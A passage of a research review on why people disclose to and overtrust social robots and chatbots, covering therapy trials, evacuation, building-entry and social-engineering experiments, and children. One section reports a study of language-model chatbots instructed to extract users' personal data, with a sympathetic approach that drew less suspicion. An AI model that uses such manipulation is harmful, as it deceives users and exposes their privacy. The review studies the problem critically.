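At these averages, if one student from each group typed 20 replies on the last day, about 8 of the robot user's replies would be high in evaluative intimacy, compared with about 2 of the chatbot user's. For 20 replies each on the first day, the figures would be about 5 and 4.

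Averaged over the two days, the share was 35% with the robot and 16% with the chatbot, a significant difference (p = 0.006). The change over time was also 23 percentage points more positive in the robot group than in the chatbot group (p = 0.01). The reported statistics imply a 95% interval of very roughly 5 to 41 points, so the effect could be anywhere from fairly modest to huge. A rough calculation from the same figures suggests that the robot group's rise is hard to explain by chance, but the chatbot group's fall could easily be chance.

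For personal facts, the averages were 29% with the robot and 21% with the chatbot, not a significant difference. The researchers conclude that evaluative intimacy responds more to the exercises than descriptive intimacy does. That may be true, but they didn't test the two measures against each other, and a significant result on only one of them doesn't show that they differ.

### How much weight the result can bear

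The analysis uses two days of data per student, although students had to do the exercises on eight days. Conversations averaged about 12 turns, so coding one reply differently could change a student's score for the day by eight points or more. A trend fitted to all the sessions would be much more convincing.

Coders agreed on evaluative intimacy for about 80% of replies. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is reasonable for such a subjective judgement, and random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. But coders who knew which machine a student had used could have been biased by it, and the paper doesn't say whether they knew.

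The companion paper on the same trial, *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2024; final version September 2026), reveals a bigger problem. Before their first session, robot users scored 66.4 on an anxiety questionnaire and chatbot users scored 46.8. Kian and colleagues attribute the gap to nerves about meeting a robot, which several students mentioned in interviews. Those nerves should have worn off by day seven, but the scores before that day's session were still 55.8 and 38.9. The robot group may have contained more anxious people. Neither paper says that the researchers assigned students at random, and groups of 12 and 14 can differ a lot even with random assignment.

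Anxious students have more worries to write about, so this could explain a good part of the overall gap in intimate replies. It explains the growth less well, because the robot group did not become more anxious during the study. Initial hesitation with an unfamiliar robot doesn't explain the growth well either, because robot users' replies were already slightly more intimate than chatbot users' replies on the first day.

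The robot's voice is another possible cause. Kian and colleagues left the chatbot silent because they thought a voice without a body would seem unnatural, and they acknowledge that they therefore can't isolate the effect of the body. In Schroeder and Schroeder's street-corner experiment, people were no more willing to share data with an app that read its replies aloud than with one that displayed them. This is slight evidence that the voice wasn't the cause, but ticking boxes about phone access is very different from doing therapy exercises for two weeks.

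The robot group also received an appealing object, a speaker and a charger, and researchers helped them set everything up at home. Some students may have felt that they owed the team more effort in return. Students also described the robot on the desk as a reminder to do the exercises. A chatbot that spoke through a speaker would test whether the voice mattered, and giving chatbot users a crocheted toy for their desks would help to test whether the object did.

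In interviews, students in all the groups, including some who filled in worksheets without a robot or chatbot, described becoming more comfortable disclosing personal thoughts. One robot user started with "surface-level stresses" such as financial aid and later wrote about isolation. A chatbot user at first avoided the subject of body image but eventually brought it up. Opening up was a more common theme among robot users. The coded replies suggest that chatbot users became less open, but nothing in the interviews points to this.

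Finally, the researchers excluded anyone who scored 15 or more out of 27 on a standard depression questionnaire. Scores in that range indicate moderately severe or severe depression. This was a sensible precaution with an untested system, but it means we can learn little from the results about the people for whom confiding in a machine would matter most, including how they would react to a bad reply.

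### Disclosure as part of the treatment

In most of the experiments covered so far, more disclosure mainly meant that someone else held more private information. Therapy also depends on disclosure, because nobody can help a person question a thought they won't reveal. *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* cites research linking patients' openness and engagement to better results, and treats evaluative intimacy as the more important kind because it involves vulnerability.

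Machines might also reach people who have nobody else to tell. *Social robots in adult psychiatry* (Kling, Haeussl and colleagues, 2025) cites Austrian figures showing that about 14% of the population needed psychotherapy within a year, but only 2.8% receive public funding for it.

So the greater intimacy with Blossom could be good news if it helped the students. Kian and colleagues measured their distress with a 45-item questionnaire on the first and last days of the study, and their anxiety before and after each session. They added a third group of 12 students who did the exercises on plain online worksheets.

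| Group | Average fall in distress score | Compulsory days on which anxiety fell significantly | Optional days used, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 8.8 | 5 of 8 | 2.1 |
| Chatbot | 1.7 | 2 of 8 | 3.7 |
| Worksheet | 17.8 | 0 of 8 | 1.1 |

Distress fell significantly with the robot and the worksheets, but not with the chatbot. It fell most with the worksheets, which weren't interactive. But these results come from separate tests within each group, so they don't establish that one method worked better than another. The robot group improved by about 7 points more than the chatbot group, but the reported intervals imply a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

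Anxiety fell significantly on more days in the robot group than in the other two groups combined. But the robot group started more anxious, which left more room for improvement. When Kian and colleagues adjusted for anxiety before each session, robot users finished 6.3 points lower than worksheet users, and chatbot users finished 6.7 points lower. Talking to the language model seems to have brought some immediate relief from anxiety, but adding a body made no visible difference.

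A later paper, *Personalized Socially Assistive Robots With End-to-End Speech-Language Models For Well-Being Support* (2025), simplifies these findings. It reports that the robot reduced distress and short-term anxiety, "outperforming chatbot and worksheet baselines". Over the two weeks, however, distress improved most with the worksheets.

Neither USC paper tests whether the students who disclosed more also improved more, so any benefit of intimacy in this trial is only inferred from therapy with humans. The worksheets' success suggests that putting a worry into words may help even without a listener. One worksheet user liked being able to share thoughts without "someone there expecting my answers".

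The trial also carried some of the risks of disclosure. The system stored video, audio and typed replies from the sessions on Amazon's cloud service. Students in all three groups worried about privacy, and a few robot users said less as a result. To catch harmful advice, the researchers had GPT-3.5 judge whether each reply was problematic, but they set the model's randomness to 2, the maximum, which is an odd choice for a safety filter. Some students in both the robot and chatbot groups felt worse after dwelling on their problems.

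There was little sign of over-reliance. In the optional week, robot users came back on fewer days than chatbot users, although the difference wasn't significant. Blossom advised one student to talk to people who cared about them, and the student went to a best friend about problems they had been putting off. Another student thought that "a robot that cute" lacked a therapist's authority. But one robot user felt ashamed that, lacking close friends, they had to confide in a robot.

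### Other robots for adult wellbeing

*A Robot-Led Intervention for Emotion Regulation* (Laban, Wang and Gunes, 2025), a University of Cambridge study, used the same generation of language model in a larger robot. Five times in two weeks, 21 students talked aloud to QTrobot, a childlike humanoid 90 centimetres tall with a face on a screen. The robot asked about good and bad experiences and used GPT-3.5 to help students see the bad ones more positively. Their answers averaged 43 seconds and grew by about 3.3 seconds per session, or 13 seconds over the study. Students also used more adjectives, and their mood was better after sessions than before them.

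This fits the idea that people open up to a robot over time, but the study had no comparison group. The topics also came in a fixed order, from positive emotions in the first session to accomplishments in the fifth, so the change in topics may explain some of the growth. Longer answers with more adjectives also aren't necessarily more intimate.

Laban, Chiang and Gunes (2025) analysed the same students again in *What People Share With a Robot When Feeling Lonely and Stressed*, and report that loneliness and stress fell over the five sessions. Loneliness fell by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The estimates look far more precise than they are, because each student rated their loneliness only twice, and these scores, 42 at most, were analysed as 753 observations. The researchers also found that lonelier students talked more about friendship and connection, which is plausible but has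 a similar problem. If it holds up, the people who most need company would also be telling a robot the most about their relationships.

Attachment may be a more serious risk in these studies than in the USC trial. Laban, Spitale and colleagues (2025) report in *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* that many of the people who talked to Pepper ten times by video missed the robot when the study ended, some felt sad, and participants asked for more meetings. The informal caregivers in the repeat study also showed some attachment. Laban, Spitale and colleagues suggest limiting the time that vulnerable people spend with such robots, presenting the robots as coaches or assistants rather than friends, and planning how the relationship will end.

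That advice has a drawback. In a study by Jeong and colleagues, described in the same review, a home robot acting as a companion built a better working relationship with people than one acting as a coach, and improved their wellbeing more. The warmth that makes people willing to work with a robot may also make the robot harder to give up. Robot coaches can still be useful elsewhere, and the review cites trials in workplaces and a public café. But they may not match a human coach. *Personalized Socially Assistive Robots With End-to-End Speech-Language Models For Well-Being Support* describes a comparison of mindfulness coaches in which both the robot and the human helped, but participants rated the human higher.

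A body might also keep people from abandoning a course of exercises. Konijn, Peeper and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT*, randomly assigned students to a text website, the same website with a motionless on-screen character, or a NAO robot, for three sessions in a week. The robot stood still throughout, so gestures couldn't influence the result. Four students dropped out, all from the text group. This suggests a benefit, but four is a very small number, and in the USC trial the chatbot users did more optional sessions than the robot users. Konijn and colleagues told participants that the system would not save their spoken answers, so the experiment can't be used to tell whether the robot led people to disclose more.

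### Newer models, and growth without a robot

None of these later studies repeats the USC comparison of disclosure with a newer model. The closest evidence suggests that people can become more open with an assistant that has no physical body. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), 24 students talked to InteLLA, a voice agent running on GPT-4o-mini, for about five minutes a day over ten daily sessions. Their comfort with discussing personal matters rose by about 0.08 points per session on a seven-point scale, or 0.7 points over the study. The other four measures, including familiarity and enjoyment, did not reliably increase.

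The students may have felt more comfortable without disclosing any more than before. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that disclosure grows only when a robot is in the room. InteLLA's ability to retrieve earlier conversations may have contributed to their comfort, since students who felt that it remembered and understood them tended to report more comfort with disclosure in the next session. One participant gave up on building a relationship with InteLLA after it forgot their cat's name.

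Blossom and the USC chatbot remembered nothing between sessions, but both occasionally said things like "Let's talk about this next time", which led some students to think they did. Many students wanted real memory so that they wouldn't have to explain their situation again. Adding it might keep people from telling a chatbot less over time, and so shrink the robot's advantage. The system would also have to store the most private things its users say.

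Better replies could have a similar effect. Students in both groups complained about generic advice from GPT-3.5, and one robot user recalled that "it always suggested to calm down". But robot users were much less critical of the model's faults, perhaps because the robot gave them something else to like. Chatbot users had only the replies to judge, so a current model, with more specific and varied replies, might improve the chatbot more than the robot.

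Some robot researchers are now studying assistants without bodies to help design robots. In *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue*, Shah and Mukhanov (2026) analysed 4,352 messages between 38 students and a wellbeing coach based on a language model. They found students steering the conversation, seeking guidance and expressing emotion, all without a robot. Giving half of such a group a robot with the same model, memory and voice would be a much fairer test of the body's effect than the USC trial.

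## Experiments on misplaced trust in robots

The students who did therapy exercises with Blossom had no particular reason to doubt it. Over-reliance is easier to see when a robot has given people a reason for doubt, by just having made a mistake or by asking for something it shouldn't. Researchers have tested this in a simulated fire, at the doors of locked buildings and in conversations about private matters, and people often did what the robot asked. But hardly any of these experiments compared the robot with a voice or a screen making the same request, so they can show that people rely too much on robots but not that the body is the cause.

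### A guide robot in a simulated fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had people follow a guide robot to a conference room, then filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. It first led some volunteers into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. The volunteers, mostly college students who didn't know the study's purpose, shut the conference room door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article until the smoke set off the alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was lit red and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could instead have left through the doorway they had entered by, which was marked with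 exit signs.

All 26 people in the main result followed the robot, although half of them had watched it guide badly minutes earlier. That group of 13 is small, but 13 out of 13 still implies that at least three-quarters of similar people would follow. The 100% figure slightly overstates how readily people followed the robot. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) mentions two more people who never left the room and another two whom the researchers removed from the study.

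It is less clear that following the robot was a mistake. As Gizmodo pointed out, the volunteers may have assumed that the robot was programmed to send them to the best exit, for example because the fire was near the other one. A robot that takes a strange route to a meeting could still have accurate information about the fire exits.

The researchers also tried some smaller variants that gave people more reason to doubt the robot. In one, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told people it had broken down, but they still followed it in the emergency. In another, the robot directed people to a dark room with furniture partly blocking the way in. Gizmodo reports that two of the six people squeezed past the furniture, two stood by the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left the way they had come. This is the clearest over-reliance in the study, and it involved two people,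 or four if waiting beside the robot counts. All six said later that they wouldn't trust the robot again.

The experiment didn't test directions from a voice or screen in the smoke, so a loudspeaker telling people to use the rear exit, or an illuminated arrow, might have worked just as well. Two possible explanations for why people followed the robot don't require a moving body. Some volunteers mentioned its sign as a reason, and the researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure.

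The study closest to a screen comparison had a very different result. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), people used their own computers to follow a simulated robot through a virtual office, and then had 30 seconds to escape from an imaginary fire. Of those the robot had led efficiently beforehand, 71% followed it to an exit, compared with only 24% of those it had taken on a detour. A related study, *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), found that the share of people who said they trusted an on-screen guide fell by 53% after it performed badly.

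The gap between 24% and 100% may not be due to the physical robot, because the two settings differed in much else, including the smoke. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in actual danger made people more inclined to trust the faulty robot. But volunteers may instead have felt quite safe because they assumed that researchers wouldn't let a robot lead them into harm. People at Yale may have made a similar assumption about the books.

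People can also rely too much on a robot they only see on a screen. While preparing the 2017 study, Robinette and colleagues tried out a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was. Some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes before they realised it had failed, and the researchers dropped this version because it took too long. Participants abandoned the on-screen robot much faster when its failure was obvious.

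*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), which continues the same research as the smoke experiment, describes physical evacuations as difficult and costly and uses headsets instead. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) ran another physical evacuation for *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, but with only 14 people and to predict how they would move. So the finding that people follow a robot they have just seen fail still depends heavily on the original experiment. It may also depend on participants being alone, since *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) mentions earlier simulations in which people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions.

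### Asking to be let in

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) had a small wheeled robot ask passers-by to let it into student residences at Harvard University. They operated it from a hiding place and ran 72 trials with 108 people. The robot carried a camera and had no right to enter. Signs at the doors told residents not to let others in behind them, and less than a week earlier an email had warned students about thieves who got in that way. In some trials, the robot carried a box of cookies and said it was making a delivery for a company the researchers had invented.

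Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues (2020), in *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, tried the same thing with Pepper outside the secured part of a building in Ghent, Belgium. Staff had strict instructions not to let anyone in. Pepper came first without a disguise and later, at lunchtime, with a pizza.

| Robot | Who met it | Let it in |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard, no disguise | One person | 3 of 16 |
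| Harvard, no disguise | A group | 10 of 14 |
| Harvard, food delivery | One person | 16 of 21 |
| Harvard, food delivery | A group | 8 of 10 |
| Ghent, no disguise | Passing staff | 8 of 20 |
| Ghent, pizza delivery | Passing staff | All of about 12 |

The robot at Harvard had the same body with and without the cookies, but people on their own were four times as likely to let it in when the cookies gave it a plausible errand. Many of those who met it without the cookies said they couldn't tell what it was for. Groups let it in much more often than individuals did, perhaps because each member felt reassured by the others or left the decision to them.

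Booth and colleagues define any successful entry as overtrust, but people had other reasons for opening the door. One woman did it only to share a video on Snapchat. People who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to help the robot (a correlation of 0.38), but they rated their trust after deciding whether to help. The researchers expected people to be more willing to let the robot out than in. Four of ten individuals let it out, but ten people are too few to tell whether the security risk made any difference.

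The most alarming result is that people helped the robot get inside in 13 of the 15 trials in which someone mentioned that it might be a bomb. However, some of them may have thought of a bomb only after the robot was inside. The researchers describe asking people who had helped what concerns or hesitations they had, which invites them to name a fear, and asking people who had refused why they had done so.

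Neither team had a voice or a screen ask to be let in, and it's hard to see how they could have, since neither would need to enter the building. The body matters here because it lets the machine carry a camera into a private building, whatever people feel about the robot. Testing whether people are unusually trusting of robots at a door would require sending a human stranger with the same story. Booth and colleagues cite a US aviation report from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Airports are very different from student residences, but the figure is no evidence that robots get in more easily than people.

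### Private questions and a gamble

Con artists often earn a person's trust with small favours before asking for something bigger. Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018), in *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, tested this pattern with iCub, a humanoid robot. ("Social engineering" means manipulating people into giving away information or access.) iCub first asked participants a series of private questions, then gave them reliable clues in a treasure hunt, and finally urged them to gamble the money they had won. Aroyo and colleagues report that people disclosed sensitive information, followed the robot's suggestions and gambled.

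People had good reason to trust iCub's clues, because the clues were right. But their reliance on its gambling advice was misplaced, because knowing where treasure is hidden doesn't make a robot a good adviser on gambling. The private questions came before the treasure hunt, so the trust iCub earned in the game can't explain why people answered them. They may have answered out of politeness, or because they thought the questions were part of the experiment.

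Aroyo and colleagues don't describe a version of the experiment in which people received the same requests through a voice or a screen. People might well also take a gamble suggested by a phone app that had just led them to the money.

A second experiment shows that people can obey a robot without trusting its judgement. In Aroyo's thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, a very human-like robot used its authority to press people to do socially inappropriate things. Most realised the requests were wrong but eventually gave in, and they held the robot morally responsible.

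The Ghent researchers also tested whether Pepper could get people to reveal personal details. Five people came to evaluate how well the robot conversed in Dutch, and the researcher left each of them alone with it. Pepper obtained about one personal detail a minute through friendly small talk, including some that could help someone reset a password. In another test, Pepper gave four people from a public library a list of office chores, two of which were security risks. All four put an unknown USB stick into a computer, and three opened a sealed envelope.

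Wolfert and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the results on chores because participants may have seen the robot as carrying the experimenter's authority. The same problem affects the conversations, since participants had agreed to help test a talking robot and could do so by answering its questions.

This was also a Wizard of Oz study, with a hidden person speaking through Pepper in an altered voice. The researchers didn't test whether the robot's body added anything by having the same person ask the same questions by phone, nor did they report measuring how much the five people trusted Pepper. *Social exposure* (2019), the security company Kaspersky's announcement of the research, states that robots "can effectively extract sensitive information from people who trust them", but five conversations are not much support for such a general claim.

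### Varying the display and the reliability together

*Validating Trust in Human-Robot Interaction Through Virtual Reality* (Rodriguez, Deep and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 119 people that varied both how the robot appeared and how often it was right, but used no physical robot. Participants worked in a simulated warehouse and decided whether each package contained the right item, with only a poor scanner to help them. After their first decision, a robotic crane sounded an alarm if it judged the item to be wrong, and they could change their minds.

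One group did this on an ordinary monitor. The other wore headsets and could pick up the virtual objects, a setup Rodriguez and colleagues treat as the embodied version. Everyone completed four rounds, in which the crane was right 100%, 91%, 75% or 50% of the time. Halfway through each round, participants received a report on their own accuracy and speed.

The crane's reliability affected how often people went along with it, and the headset did not. This is consistent with people judging a machine by its record rather than its form. But the effect of reliability is hard to interpret. When the crane was 91% accurate, people sent more packages in the second half of the round, both when it stayed silent and when it sounded the alarm. If they had come to trust the crane more, they would have sent fewer packages after an alarm. They were probably hurrying, since quick decisions earned more money,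 and Rodriguez and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

There was one hint that the headset mattered. People sometimes finished an order in under two seconds, which the researchers interpret as leaving the decision to the robot. This became more common over time, especially with headsets. The researchers call the difference statistically significant in their conclusion, but they report a p-value of 0.07 in their results. The reported statistics suggest that only about 27 of the 119 participants were in that analysis.

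The experiment involved a warehouse crane that sounds an alarm, which is very different from a companion robot that asks about someone's day. It therefore provides little evidence about social robots, and no good evidence that embodiment makes people overlook a machine's errors.

### Chatbots built to collect personal details

Text chatbots can get people to disclose personal information without having a body or voice. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots running on three freely available language models. Some chatbots had ordinary instructions. The rest were instructed to collect personal data by asking outright, by helping with the user's request first, or by helping first and also offering sympathy and reassurance. Participants learned the study's full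 purpose only afterwards.

More than 90% of the people who talked to a data-collecting chatbot disclosed personal data, compared with 24% of people who were given a form that offered a more personalised chat in return. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports that people disclosed up to 12.5 times more personal information to data-collecting chatbots than to ordinary ones. The ordinary chatbots are a weak baseline because nobody had instructed them to ask for any.

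The differences among the data-collecting chatbots are more informative. Those that asked outright collected about as much data as those that helped first, and both collected significantly more than the sympathetic ones. But people found the sympathetic chatbots less of a privacy risk, trusted them as much as the ordinary ones, and were less likely than people who used the other two kinds to report giving false or incomplete answers. The sympathetic approach is called the most effective in the paper's abstract, which is true only if avoiding suspicion matters more than the amount of data collected.

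People trusted the sympathetic chatbots more but told more to the ones that asked outright. Trust and disclosure didn't go together in the Carnegie Mellon health interview either, so trust evidently isn't a good guide to how much people disclose. It may matter more for whether they tell the truth and notice that something is wrong.

Zhan and colleagues counted the pieces of information that people disclosed. The most common were age, hobbies and country, and people disclosed health conditions and income less often. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to chat with the system, so some of their openness may have been cooperation with the study, as in Ghent.

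These results show that a machine can draw out personal details without a body, but they don't show whether a body would draw out more. Together with the trials at the residences, they suggest that how a machine makes its request can matter a great deal. In those trials, 19% of individuals let the robot in when it had no errand, and 76% let the same robot in when it had one. Few experiments that changed only the body have found differences that large.

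The obvious next experiment would test the same three approaches with a chat window, a smart speaker and a robot. A body might help the sympathetic approach by adding rapport and hurt the direct one by adding embarrassment, but these studies didn't test either effect.

Even if robots proved more persuasive, chatbots would probably remain the bigger threat for now. Someone has to buy a robot and put it in front of people. But Zhan and colleagues point out that anyone can publish a chatbot by writing a set of instructions, and that OpenAI's store alone held more than three million chatbots.

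### Repairing trust and warning people

Designers of useful robots want people to forgive an occasional mistake, and the 2015 evacuation simulation mainly tested ways to achieve this. After taking a detour, the robot apologised or promised to do better, either straight away or during the emergency. The early messages had no significant effect, but with the later ones, people followed the robot about as often as one that had made no mistake. Telling people that the robot's exit was closer also worked, even though it was about as far away as the marked one.

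Robinette and colleagues conclude that timing is critical, but their evidence is stronger for promises than for apologies. The late promise did significantly better than the early one, while the two apologies did not differ significantly. The researchers also left out people who couldn't remember the robot's message. Those who remembered it had presumably paid more attention to the robot and may have been more willing to follow it anyway, so leaving out the others would exaggerate the benefit of any message.

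None of these messages made the robot better at finding exits. A well-timed apology could therefore restore people's trust in a robot whether or not the robot is reliable.

Warning people about a faulty robot may be harder than gaining their trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers behind the smoke experiment as writing that robots in dangerous situations must work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". But some of their volunteers followed the robot even after an experimenter told them it had broken down. Perhaps they assumed that someone had fixed it, since by then it was lit up and giving directions.

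A later treasure hunt helps explain why people overlook a robot's faults. In *Expectations Vs. Reality*, Aroyo, Pasquali and colleagues (2021) had 68 people play with an iCub robot that had several hardware failures. Pasquali (2022), in *Social Engineering Defense Solutions Through Human-Robot Interaction*, reports that players' trust fell only if they noticed all the faults or the robot explained them. A jerky arm doesn't obviously make a clue less reliable, so people may need an explanation of why a fault matters for the robot's advice. This fits the on-screen mazes, where people kept following a lost robot until they understood it was lost.

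Some researchers now want robots to give the warnings themselves. Penn State's *CAREER* project aims to build evacuation robots that help people judge how far to trust them. Pasquali had people play through a story full of attempts to trick them, while the robot head Furhat argued against their decisions. Preliminary results suggest that Furhat changed some of their minds. But this protection depends on who controls the robot. Wolfert and colleagues cite work showing that hackers can watch through Pepper's cameras. Someone who has learned to act on a robot's warnings might also act on a false warning from a hacked robot.

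## Children who confide in robots and AI toys

Most people in the experiments so far were adults, and many were student volunteers. Children may have more to gain from a machine they can confide in, because a child who feels low or is being bullied often depends on an adult noticing. They may also be easier to mislead, and some toys now sold for them run on language models built for adults.

### Wellbeing questionnaires read aloud by a robot

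The best-known evidence that children open up to robots comes from a University of Cambridge study, *Can Robots Help in the Evaluation of Mental Wellbeing in Children?* (Abbasi and colleagues, 2022), in which a NAO robot gave two standard questionnaires to 28 children aged 8 to 13. One was a short mood questionnaire with statements like "You felt lonely". The other had 25 statements about anxiety, panic and low mood, with a top score of 75. The children had already answered the longer questionnaire online, and their parents had filled in a version about them.

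The researchers sorted the children into three groups by their answers to the mood questionnaire. The most troubled group gave the robot more negative answers than they had given on the form, and the least troubled group gave it more positive ones. Abbasi and colleagues concluded that the robot seemed the most suitable of the three methods for spotting problems. Abbasi suggested in a University of Cambridge announcement that children "feel like they won't get into trouble if they share secrets with" the robot.

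The way the researchers grouped the children weakens this conclusion. They sorted them by their answers to one of the robot's questionnaires, then compared their answers to the other, from the same session, with a form from an earlier day. A child who was having a bad morning, or who tends to choose the gloomiest option when speaking aloud, would probably score high on both of the robot's questionnaires. That child would land in the troubled group and seem to have understated their problems on the form. A child in an unusually good mood would show the reverse. The pattern could therefore appear even if children were just as frank on the form. If the researchers had sorted the children by their answers on the form, the children might well have seemed more open on the form than with the robot.

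Averages for all the children avoid this problem, and they show no sign that the children disclosed more to the robot. *Robotising Psychometrics* (Abbasi, Ford and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed data from 36 children who had met the robot in person, including some who joined after the first study. Its figures imply an average score of about 13 with the robot and 14 on the form. The paper also reports that the children's answers fitted a single underlying factor better when the robot asked the questions. This suggests the answers were more consistent, but not necessarily more honest.

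*A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions* (Abbasi, Laban and colleagues, 2024) repeated the interview by video call with 40 new children, who each met NAO three times. Scores averaged 12.6 with the robot, 11.2 on the form and 9.1 according to their parents. In the first session, the 14 children in the most troubled group had a median score of 26 with the robot, 9 on the form and 8.5 according to their parents.

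The researchers had again formed the groups from answers to the robot, but the gap is large enough to need explaining. The children whose answers to the robot suggested the most trouble looked fairly ordinary on the form and to their parents. They may have hidden their troubles from everyone except the robot. Or their answers that day may have reflected a passing mood, which would fit the fall in their median score to 18.5 in both later sessions. A clinician's independent assessment could have shown which method was right, but the researchers compared the robot only with the form and the parents.

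The online form may also have inhibited some children, because the researchers emailed the links to parents and a child could have answered with a parent looking on. If a parent's presence was the reason, a tablet used in private might have worked as well as a robot. However, parents also stayed within earshot of the video calls, and in the first study they watched from the next room.

This research can't show what the robot's body added, because no child answered the same questions read aloud by a tablet or smart speaker. The closest comparison is between the children who met NAO in person and those who met it by video. Their questionnaire scores did not differ significantly, which doesn't support the idea that the robot has to be in the room. The comparison is rough, though, because the in-person group came from Cambridgeshire and the video group came from several countries, with the largest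 number from Tajikistan.

In the video study, children in the most troubled group also rated the robot more highly as a confidant than those in the least troubled group did (a median of 37 against 33), but felt more anxious about it (21 against 15). The children who might benefit most from talking to a robot may therefore also find it the most unsettling.

### Secrets and bullying

In an early, preliminary experiment, Cindy Bethel and colleagues tested whether children aged four to six would share a secret with a robot as readily as with an adult. A researcher told each child a secret and asked them not to share it. The children played follow-the-leader with an adult and a humanoid robot, and during a break they were asked questions designed to get them to reveal the secret. They were as likely to tell the robot as the adult, and they needed a similar amount of prompting.

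A robot can coax a secret out of a child as easily as an adult can. That might encourage people who interview children about mistreatment, but it might worry parents. The comparison was with a person, so a voice from a speaker might have worked too.

The group then studied bullying in *Using Robots to Interview Children about Bullying* (Bethel et al., 2016), in which a robot questioned 30 children aged 8 to 12 and a person questioned another 30. Nine of the 60 said someone had bullied them in the past month. The researchers found few significant differences between the two interviewers. Children were more likely to tell the robot that fellow students got teased about their looks, but one or two differences can easily arise by chance when researchers compare answers to many questions.

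In the Cambridge announcement, Abbasi says other researchers have found that children are more likely to tell a robot than an adult that they are being bullied. This experiment does little to support that claim, because the difference it found concerned what happened to other children.

### Where children think their words go

A later pair of experiments at Mississippi State University produced better evidence about what children believe than about what they disclose. *User expectations of privacy in robot assisted therapy* (Henkel, Baugus and colleagues, 2019) analysed 142 interviews about bullying with children aged 8 to 17. Some children talked to one of three humanoid robots, and others to a man or a woman. Two hidden researchers ran every interview, choosing the robot's lines or sending the human interviewer's lines to a teleprompter behind the child. This kept the questions much more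 alike than if the humans had improvised.

Afterwards, another researcher asked the children open questions about the interviewer. Of those who had talked to a robot, 19% said it would protect their privacy, compared with 7% of those who had talked to a person. Another 11% of the robot group and 3% of the other group mentioned that the interviewer hadn't judged them. The combined difference was statistically significant, though small. Since nobody asked directly about privacy, other children may have held the same belief without mentioning it.

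Several children reasoned that a robot would have nothing to gain from repeating what they said. This is sensible about the robot's motives but overlooks the people who operate it. The researchers had told every child that they were recording the session, and three cameras and several microphones sent it to a control room. One child, however, stopped talking because "it's a robot and I don't know where it was going to".

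Older children were no more suspicious than younger ones. Among those aged 12 to 17, 44% of the robot group mentioned privacy or not being judged, compared with 15% of the human group. Among the younger children, the figures were 18% and 9%. Henkel and colleagues suggest that the older children may have cared more about privacy or been better at explaining their views.

Of the children who talked to a robot, 63% thought it understood how they felt, compared with 85% of those who talked to a person. So some children may feel safe telling a robot a secret without expecting much help from it.

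These findings concern robots and people, but a child might also believe that a tablet, or any other machine, won't tell anyone. To find out whether a body makes the misunderstanding worse, researchers would need to give the same interview through a tablet and through a speaker, then ask the children who they thought could hear their answers.

### Agreeing with robots that are wrong

Children may also let robots sway their judgement in a way that adults don't. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) tested this with Solomon Asch's experiment from the 1950s. Participants looked at a line on a screen and said which of three other lines matched its length. Three companions answered aloud first, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer.

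The researchers tested 60 adults, who did the task alone, with three people or with three NAO robots. The adults made more mistakes on the 12 trick rounds when the people gave wrong answers, but the robots had no significant effect. The researchers also tested 43 children aged seven to nine, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. Those with the robots did significantly worse on the trick rounds, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answers.

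The 74% is a share of the children's mistakes, not of all their answers. Each round had two wrong options, so about half of the mistakes would have matched the robots' if children had chosen between them at random. The children with robots did no worse than the others on the six rounds in which the robots answered correctly, so distraction is an unlikely explanation.

Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have deferred to the robots because of the adult's authority. An adult ran the session at their school, called it an "eye test" and treated the robots as fellow participants with names (Snap, Crackle and Pop). Vollmer and colleagues argue that this would still be a kind of peer pressure, since somebody will always own a robot and back it. A toy that a parent has bought and put in a child's bedroom also has an adult's backing.

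The experiment also doesn't show whether children follow robots more than they follow other children, because it had no group with child companions. It didn't test three voices from speakers or three characters on a tablet either. The robots sometimes turned to look at the child after answering, which the researchers intended as social pressure and which a speaker couldn't do. But the children might also have followed unanimous voices from speakers.

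This is still a more worrying result than the secret-sharing one. The children could easily judge the lines for themselves, but most of what a talking toy tells them is harder to check.

### What testers heard from AI toys

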